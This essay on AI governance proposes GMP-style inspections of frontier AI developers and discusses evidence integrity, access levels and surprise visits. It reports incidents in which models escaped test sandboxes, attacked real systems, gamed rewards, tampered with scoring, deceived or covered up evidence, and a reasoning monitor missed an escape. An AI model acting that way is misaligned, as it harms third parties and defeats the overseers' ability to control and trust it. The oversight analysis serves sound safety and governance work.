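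Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with pharmaceuticals, where they say regulation attaches to individual products. Drug development changes little from year to year, and a maker's later actions rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. An AI developer, like a bank, can make an existing product unsafe through a later mistake. This is a good argument against relying on a single approval before release, but a much weaker one against the GMP comparison, because GMP covers the whole operation of a plant. Ranbaxy's false data also led officials to question every application that depended on the two plants involved, so drug regulators already treat some failures as problems with the company rather than with a single product. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how intrusive the oversight should be, and the options they describe range from simple disclosure to the continuous inspections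 that nuclear plants face.

If dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss them. Proponents of such a law acknowledge this gap and have no good answer for regulating those developers, but they would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put this kind of resilience at the center of their position. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defenses in addition to making the models themselves behave well. Of these defenses, they consider resilience the most neglected. They also think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could test drugs faster, rather than treating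 slow trials as a permanent limit on what AI can achieve.

They do not discuss factory-style inspections, but their argument suggests a limit to what inspections could achieve. US border officials can detain pills from a foreign plant that refuses inspectors, but anyone can download model weights published in another country. Inspecting the leading developers would not stop an attacker from using an uninspected developer's model against a hospital. It could still reduce risks inside the leading developers, including theft of their most capable models, and might give everyone else earlier warning of what to prepare for.

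### Where the comparison is weakest

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) reject treating AI like an older technology, an "analogy trap" that they say has produced overlapping and often contradictory rules. This is a fair warning against copying the FDA's whole system. A government could still borrow one method, such as checking a company's reports against its raw data, without treating AI as a kind of drug. Whether a particular method would work depends on more specific differences between drug makers and AI developers.

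A drug factory makes the same product repeatedly, and much of GMP exists to keep the batches consistent. A developer trains a given model once and then copies it exactly, so there is no comparable manufacturing stage to inspect. The next model may be larger, use a different training method and have abilities the previous one lacked.

The usual reply is that developers repeat some procedures even though their models change. For every major model, staff run evaluations, compare the results with the company's thresholds and decide whether to release it. Inspectors could check those steps as they check a quality unit's review of a drug batch. Just as drug makers test a sterilizer by placing microbes inside, a developer could plant a known flaw in a test model to see whether its evaluators find it. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that they could find a different flaw in a more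 capable model.

Another difference is that a drug has a defined use and a general-purpose model does not. A drug's label names the disease and the dose, and the manufacturer can set standards for purity and strength accordingly. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that FDA-style checks fit specific applications best, such as a model that a hospital uses for a particular task. For the underlying model, it may be impossible to identify all the potential harms in advance, and the institute suggests financial regulation as a better guide. Stein and Dunlop reply that the real obstacle is limited understanding, not the number of uses. Regulators can approve some medical software with a wide range of purposes because they understand how it could cause harm and where they could intervene, but they often lack this understanding of general-purpose models. For example, if a criminal uses a model to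 write code for stealing personal data, the risk may have arisen when the model learned to program, or only when the developer released it without adequate safeguards.

An inspector would not need a complete list of harms. California's SB 53 already names a few kinds of catastrophe, and officials could check whether a developer had assessed those risks as it had promised in its safety framework. But under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework, whereas GMP sets minimum requirements for every manufacturer. Unless the law also set a minimum standard, inspections could reward developers for writing vague or undemanding frameworks, because those would be easy to comply with, while a more careful company might fail because it had promised more.

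GMP also draws on decades of known failures. Identity tests, equipment logs and second signatures guard against mistakes that factories have made. AI has a much shorter history, and officials who wrote detailed rules too early might force companies to spend time on tests that do little good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". He would begin with transparency laws and use what they reveal to write stricter ones later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this is too slow, since Amodei himself expected powerful AI within one or two years.

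The history of GMP gives some support to both sides. After the sulfathiazole disaster, the FDA imposed controls without waiting for decades of evidence, but it knew what had gone wrong. AI regulators may have to write some rules before a comparable disaster has happened, and they will probably get some of those rules wrong.

Officials would have less trouble with rules about honest records, which they could write without a mature science of AI risk. In a drug laboratory, it is misconduct to repeat a test until it passes and report only the last result, whatever the drug is for. Hiding a failed AI evaluation, or changing its threshold after seeing the score, could be treated the same way.

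## What would an inspector examine at an AI developer?

Rules about honest records help only if inspectors know which records to ask for. Inspectors could draw up a list from GMP, because most of what a drug inspector examines has a rough equivalent at a frontier developer.

| At a drug plant | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer | What an inspector would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | The safety framework and the working instructions for each test | Do staff follow them? |
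| Batch record | The record of training and evaluations | Can the company trace each reported score to raw logs? |
| Quality unit | Whoever can block a release | Can anyone overrule them? |
| Deviation report | Incident investigation | Did the company find the cause, and what else did the fault affect? |
| Change control | Rules for changing a model after testing | Who decided that the test results still applied? |
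| Retained samples | Stored model versions | Can the company repeat a test on the same version? |

### Procedures and records

A safety framework is much less detailed than a GMP procedure. A drug laboratory's written method specifies even the weight of the sample and the settings of the instrument. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into tiers. A model in the top tier for cyberattacks could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it bases the final decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. AI inspectors would therefore need the developer's detailed testing instructions as well as its framework, including the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model can use and what counts as success.

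Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a model's scores in a Capabilities Report and describe its safeguards and how well they work in a Safeguards Report. These reports resemble the summary pages of a batch record. The raw evidence is in the transcripts, step-by-step logs of what a model wrote and did in each test. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. Software picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review. An earlier, narrower search had missed a serious incident. Inspectors would depend on searches like these, so they would have to check how the company ran them, as drug inspectors do with laboratory data.

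### The power to block a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders advises on whether a model is ready, but senior management can approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On paper, this gives the group less authority than a drug company's quality unit, which makes the decision itself.

For GPT-6 Astra, a model it described in September 2026, OpenAI added an evaluation of alignment, or how far a model behaves as its developer intends. The evaluation can block even internal use of the model. This is closer to the power of a drug plant's quality unit, provided nobody can quietly waive the result. Inspectors would ask who can waive it and whether anyone has.

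### Faults, late changes and stored versions

The AI equivalent of a drug plant's deviation report is an incident investigation, which at OpenAI covers the root cause, scope and impact. Scope matters because a fault in one test environment may have spoiled many other tests.

Change control is harder because developers often keep adjusting a model after testing it. They may fine-tune it, compress it, or use it to train a smaller one. If the original model stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, the company ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for these versions unless it has reason to believe their abilities have risen significantly. This rule is sensible because full retesting after every small change would be slow and expensive, but it works only if someone checks for signs that abilities have risen. An inspector would ask for a dated assessment of each change made after testing.

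The same discipline applies to training. Reinforcement learning relies on simulated tasks called environments, and a flawed environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company began producing environments faster than it could check them. In April 2026 it froze all changes to them for about a month, wrote a common specification and required staff to re-certify each repaired environment before using it again. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

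Anthropic also tested what such flaws can do by training a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several models Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and the setting was artificial, but the results link a specific fault in the training process to dangerous behavior. AI regulators have few such links.

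Drug companies keep samples of each batch so that they can test them later. A stored model is a better sample than a pill because it does not decay and testing does not use it up. Anthropic used a saved version of a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026, when it discarded three days of training because the model had begun gaming its rewards. Customers use more than the model's weights, so to repeat a test, a developer also needs the instructions, tools and safety filters that surrounded the model at the time.

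### Following one model back from its release

Suppose inspectors have access to a developer's records (the next section considers this access) and pick a model released on June 20. The developer reported that the model solved 18% of 50 cyberattack tasks. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 30%.

The inspectors first ask which version of the model the staff tested. A developer can identify a version by its hash, a short string that software calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if any weight changes. The hash in the June 2 test record does not match the released model's hash. Staff explain that they trained the model for another ten days after the test to make its answers clearer.

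A mismatch between the two versions can have a good reason. OpenAI, for example, tests for dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. So inspectors need to see how the two versions are related. They also need a decision, written before June 20, that explains why the extra training could not have made the model much better at cyberattacks.

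Next they read the raw logs. The model solved nine of the 50 tasks, as reported. But in 20 of the others, the test software crashed before the model could do anything, and the scoring program counted each crash as a failure. The model solved nine of the 30 tasks that ran properly, or 30%, which reaches the threshold.

The logs also show one attempt at each task, although the working instructions called for ten. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Repeating a test in a drug laboratory can help a bad batch pass, but with AI models, too few attempts make a capable one look weak. For this kind of reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

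Finally, the inspectors interview the manager who signed the release. They ask what she had read, how long she had to read it, whether anyone had recommended waiting and whether she could have refused. The review before release was too shallow if she saw only the 18%, and the problem is more serious if she knew about the crashes. The inspectors compare her answers with the written justification for the release, which at OpenAI should also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it.

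The inspectors could record that the developer had scored 20 crashed tests as failures and made one attempt where its instructions required ten, without having to conclude that the model was dangerous. The developer could then repeat the tests on the stored version of the model.

Outside assessors already do some work of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organizations, including METR, which evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site work and discussions with employees. Unlike drug inspectors, these assessors need the company's agreement to visit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends that private auditors see models, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The auditors' findings would lapse automatically once a change to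 the system undermined the assumptions behind them.

### A test environment left open to the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January.

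All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. In the most elaborate incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

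GMP exists partly to catch faults like this one. The test procedure relied on a sealed environment, but nobody had properly checked that it was sealed before the tests began. An inspector with no expertise in AI risk might have found the open connection by trying to load a website from a test machine. But the fault was in a contractor's environment, so an inspector confined to Anthropic's own systems could have missed it.

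Anthropic's corrections also resemble GMP. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. Under these practices, testers should verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model what it may and may not attack. They should run a monitor that stops the exercise if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic wants testers to give the model an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a statement about its surroundings that may be false.

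Better equipment checks would probably have prevented the incidents, but they would not have revealed how the models behave when such checks fail. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It changed its mind in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the stored transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

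Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the setting was real. An inspector who only confirmed that staff had run every planned test correctly would also have missed this gap.

The revised explanation also shows why inspectors should not rely on incident reports alone. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. When the company tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, it found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning made the environment seem simulated. Inspectors would therefore need logs of the model's actions, and preferably a stored copy of the model to rerun, as well as the model's own account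 of why it acted.

### A model rejected before release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*).

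This is much like a drug plant's quality unit rejecting a batch. It shows that a developer's own checks can stop a major product weeks before launch. It is weaker evidence that those checks are reliable, because outsiders would seldom learn of a model that passed when it should have failed.

An inspector would ask whether OpenAI had set a limit for deception before it ran the tests, how far the model had exceeded it, whether any model already on sale had done as badly, and who could have overruled the safety staff. Drug companies have to keep rejected material apart from usable stock, though they may reprocess some of it under written procedures. A rejected model can stay on the company's computers, where staff might use it for research or train it further, so the inspector would also check what restrictions the company had placed on it.

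### Whose standard would inspectors apply?

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, though it had paused some tests and some of its riskier training. Both companies were judging themselves largely by rules they had written, and no shared rule specified when either had to stop or what it had to fix before restarting.

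OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to the development of any model with "Critical" abilities until the company had specified matching safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, and on September 1 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Inspectors could find out when staff first had evidence of Critical abilities, when managers approved the new safeguards and what training took place in between. However, they would be checking OpenAI against a rule that the company wrote and could change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company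 already considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a common standard. It sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at AI companies, summarizes the chapter's requirements. An inspector could easily check some of them, but others leave a lot to judgment.

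| Subject | What records could settle | What inspectors would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Whether evaluators had the recommended 20 business days or more before release | Whether their access, staff and computing power were "adequate" |
| Outside evaluators | Whether the company engaged any for a new model | Whether the model was "similarly safe or safer", which removes the duty |
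| Security | Whether the company's goal covers outside attackers, insiders and a model copying itself out | Whether its defenses can meet that goal |
| Serious incidents | Whether it reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and kept documents for five years | Whether it found the real root cause |
| Risk staff | Whether they have a channel for raising concerns | Whether they are independent in practice |

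The Code gives inspectors much more to work with than a company's promises alone, but developers still make many of the important choices about how much risk is acceptable. For example, OpenAI wrote its own risk tiers and describes those for manipulation and most loss-of-control risks as exploratory.

More detailed standards are at an early stage. The AI Act allows for a European harmonised standard as another route to compliance. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. The following month, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for harmonized frameworks on transparency and accountability. The company is also working with others in the industry on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Voluntary standards may arrive sooner than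 laws, but developers will be writing the standards they have to meet.

### Principles or detailed rules

A common standard could be very general or very specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier and less expensive to enforce than principles, and they give companies more certainty about what to do. But rules can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better to new circumstances.

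Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mainly with principles, that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and that more rules be added over time. They assume that many safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

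The history of drug regulation shows the danger of relying on principles alone, since the FDA spelled out what "adequate" controls were only after the sulfathiazole disaster. The incidents at Anthropic could likewise prompt specific rules for AI tests. One such rule could require developers to confirm before each run that the test environment is isolated, unless the test needs internet access. This rule would be short and easy to check, and it should stay useful as models improve.

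A rule that set a maximum test score would go out of date much faster. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built another version from 20 more recent flaws because it was concerned that the model's training might have included material from the original. For now, detailed rules look better suited to records and test conditions, while principles look better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

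### Can a company pass by following a weak framework?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to comply with its own framework. Inspectors could also fault a framework for omitting a subject the law requires. But a company whose framework covers every required subject can set undemanding standards and still comply by meeting them.

Suppose one developer's framework promises ten attempts at each dangerous task, but the developer makes only eight. Another developer promises one attempt and makes it. Only the first has broken its framework, but its tests are more likely to detect a dangerous ability. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would reveal the ability 57% of the time, compared with 10% for one attempt.

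Drug law partly solves this problem by requiring manufacturers to follow "current" practice, and an AI law could include a similar duty. Under such a duty, once most developers verify that their test environments are isolated, an inspector could fault one that does not, even if its framework doesn't cover isolation.

With so few frontier developers, however, the companies under inspection would largely decide what counts as current practice, and they might lower it together. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. One careless company could still lead others to lower their standards, though a legal minimum would limit how far.

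Until such a minimum exists, inspectors could still record what they find, as drug inspectors do on Form 483. For example, they could note that a threshold is too vague to test or that an evaluation is too easy. The regulator might have no power to penalize the company for these flaws, but it would learn which minimum requirements to write first.

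## Can the evidence be inspected, and would surprise help?

Inspectors can report a weak test or a vague threshold only if the evidence still exists and is genuine. Almost all of an AI developer's evidence is digital. A doctored file can look exactly like the original, without the correction fluid that may reveal a change to a paper batch record, and an employee in another city can alter it while the inspectors are still signing in. Software can make later changes easier to detect than they would be on paper, but the developer has to install it before anyone has a reason to cheat.

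### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What an inspector could learn | How easily staff could alter or move it | What would make it more trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Which version the company tested or released, and how it behaves | Easy to copy or delete, but any change alters the hash | A hash sent to the regulator at the time, and a stored copy to rerun |
| Training and evaluation logs | Which tests staff ran, how often and with what results | Easy on an ordinary file system | Tamper-evident logs, compared with records of computer use |
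| Source code | How the company scored a test and when it changed the method | Most systems keep old versions, but an administrator can rewrite the history | A copy of the history outside the administrator's control |
| Internal messages | Who knew about a problem, and when | Easy to delete, or to avoid by using private phones | Retention duties, and the recipients' copies |
| Deployment settings | Which version and which safety filters customers are getting | Staff can change them in minutes and change them back | An automatic log of every change, and test purchases |
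| Staff testimony | Why people acted as they did, and what they never wrote down | Managers can coach or intimidate witnesses | Private interviews, checked against the records |

Although a model's weights are the product, an inspector would learn far less from reading them than from reading a batch record. People write batch records for other people to read, with labels, units and limits, so an inspector who sees that a sterilizer reached 115°C when the procedure called for 121°C knows at once that something went wrong.

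A single weight in a model might be 0.0137, and no procedure specifies what it should have been. Its effect depends on billions of other weights, and no group of them is labeled "can write a computer virus". Reading every weight in a model with 500 billion of them, at one per second, would take about 16,000 years and still not reveal whether the model was dangerous.

Inspectors would learn much more by running the model, but it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this problem among the limitations of its own assessment.

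Source code is easier to interpret. In the earlier example of the model released on June 20, the scoring program counted crashed tests as failures. An inspector who can program could find that rule in the code, and the code's history would normally show who wrote it and when.

Inspectors can check some deployment settings without entering the building or giving the company notice. They can open an ordinary customer account and try the model, much as a drug regulator can buy tablets from a pharmacy. But they would see only what the public version does that day. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a released model can hide how capable the underlying model is.

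Staff testimony can reveal things that logs don't record, such as experiments that nobody ran. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had once left some ideas untested because coding each one could take up to two days. Staff are less reliable when they estimate quantities. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but someone who had only the poll could easily have mistaken employees' speed at their own work for the pace of model improvement.

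Inspectors need the original records as well as the company's summary of them. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative answer, a mistake that can matter in a small survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not establish this, partly because the survey was so small.

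### Making digital records hard to alter

A hash can show that a developer tested one version of a model and released another, but only if the hash in the test record is genuine. The developer could guarantee that by sending the hash to the regulator on the day of the test. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, a common type that is only 32 bytes long. A model cannot be reconstructed from its hash, so a regulator could keep thousands of hashes without holding anything worth stealing.

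If the hashes differ for an innocent reason, such as compression to make the model cheaper to run, inspectors could send the same requests to both versions and compare the answers.

Developers can protect a log by chaining its entries together. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it and H is the hash function. If somebody edits or deletes entry 500, the hash at that point and every hash after it change. The developer could recalculate them all, but the last one would no longer match the copy it had already sent to the regulator. A developer that sent the latest hash every evening could not secretly rewrite entries from earlier days.

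Chaining cannot show whether an entry was true when it was logged, or reveal a test that nobody logged. To catch unreported tests, the regulator could require developers to register each test before it starts. Inspectors could then compare the register with the automatic records of jobs run on the developer's chips. These records would reveal unreported repeat runs, as the injection log on a chromatograph does.

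The developer's own models may also be able to access and edit the logs, since companies increasingly use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Drug laboratories do not face this risk with their instruments. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and it recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

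None of these methods helps if the company deletes the underlying data. The chain would reveal the deletion but could not restore the data, so the law would also need to require retention. Drug makers must keep records for at least a year after the batch expires. A model has no expiry date, so a rule might require the company to keep the data for several years after it stops using the model. The rule should cover every version the company tested and whatever else is needed to repeat the tests, and it should require the company to turn off automatic deletion of messages about a release.

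Storage would not be a serious obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Security is a stronger objection, because every stored copy is another that a thief could take.

### How much access do reviewers need?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model, without explaining exactly what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

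| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
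| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internals and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, they can red-team a model more effectively if they can see its activations, the numbers it computes internally while working on a request. More time also lets evaluators debug and rerun their tests, but they often get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

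These levels describe access for testing a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and they suggest it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

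That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy GMP inspections, because drug inspectors prepare for the possibility of false records. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early attempt by an outside group to check a developer's safety argument using internal material. METR thought this review came much closer to proper scrutiny than earlier efforts, but said its practices would not be robust if a developer tried to game it. Government inspectors might do better if they could demand records and punish lies, but they would still lack some of the technical tools that AAL-4 requires.

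### Reviewing secrets on the developer's premises

Giving evaluators access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to get past them, and attackers would value the evaluator's notes. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can help somebody work out its size and design. Charnock and colleagues also worry that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

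Attackers also target outside reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename.

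One remedy is to keep sensitive material on site, where reviewers can read documents in a guarded room and use temporary accounts that show them only what they need, while the system records every file they open. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use such controls. Brundage and colleagues would let only a few of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. AI software could also summarize material too sensitive for any outsider to read directly, although somebody would then have to check the software.

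Encryption methods may eventually let evaluators test a model's internals without seeing its weights. For now, they can be slow on large models, and some require all parties to be online at once.

On-site review weakens surprise. If inspectors search the company's files on its own computers, managers may be able to see every search and work out what the inspectors suspect. Drug inspectors accept a similar problem when they ask an employee to operate the laboratory's computer. An AI inspector could hide the target by copying many more records than needed to a separate system inside the building and searching them there, where the company can't watch. Both the inspector and the developer would have to trust that system.

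### What METR saw at Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR assessment from October 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained material missing from the public version. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

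The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reading a single private document also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. But they did not have the logs behind that document, so they were like a drug inspector who can read the summary of a batch record and none of the laboratory data.

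METR had much better access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August 12 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The information Anthropic provided included training measurements, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

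METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI.

The private records also changed how one of Anthropic's public statements looked. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall figure was higher, though it considered the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly two"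 would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator would want to know that before the next model, and an inspector without the private figures might have missed it.

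Anthropic still controlled the access. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

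Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the company down. METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review, but that review was short and drew on one document, and a deeper review covers more that a company may want to hide.

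Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some details could be useful to malicious actors. These are real concerns, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that the science of losing control over AI is too young for outsiders to rely on a verdict they cannot check. Companies do not yet make standard claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled methods for testing them.

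A government inspectorate could ease this conflict without publishing everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and, in some cases, give regulators the full one. The FDA also removes trade secrets from inspection reports before publishing them, but its inspectors have already seen those secrets, and the agency decides what to remove. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the company would no longer decide which evidence its overseers could use.

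### What could a developer change in an hour, a week or a month?

METR made all its visits by agreement. How much more it would have found by arriving unannounced depends on what Anthropic could have changed with the notice it had, and on whether it wanted to change anything.

In an hour, staff could delete messages, turn on a safety filter or monitor they had left off, or disconnect a suspicious project from the main network. They could also copy a model's weights to another country before the opening meeting ended, since a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. The original would still be there, though, and deleting it would be hard to explain if the regulator already had its hash.

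A week's notice would give managers time to write the missing justification for an earlier change, agree on what to tell the inspectors and rerun a short test until it gave a better result. The Indian drug workers who backdated records before an FDA visit had to fill them in by hand. An AI developer could have a model draft thousands of consistent records in an afternoon, so a dishonest company might need much less than a week.

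With a month's notice, a developer could repeat its full set of evaluations or train a model to do better on a particular test. It could also correct real faults, as Anthropic did when it froze its training environments for about a month. The inspector would get a misleadingly good picture of how the company normally works, but the public might still be safer.

Advance notice can even help uncover faults. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found the transcripts behind the fourth break-in, which the company's first search had missed, while gathering files to share with METR. An inspector who arrived without warning might have received only the incomplete set. A cooperative company may learn a lot by preparing for an inspection.

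Advance notice of an inspection matters for records mainly if the developer has not already sealed them. A developer that sent the regulator a hash of its logs every evening could not secretly rewrite an old log, even with a month's notice. One that sealed nothing might be able to alter its records while inspectors waited a few minutes at the front desk. Inspectors would therefore need a data-preservation order that took effect before they arrived, and they would have to serve it on the developer's cloud provider as well.

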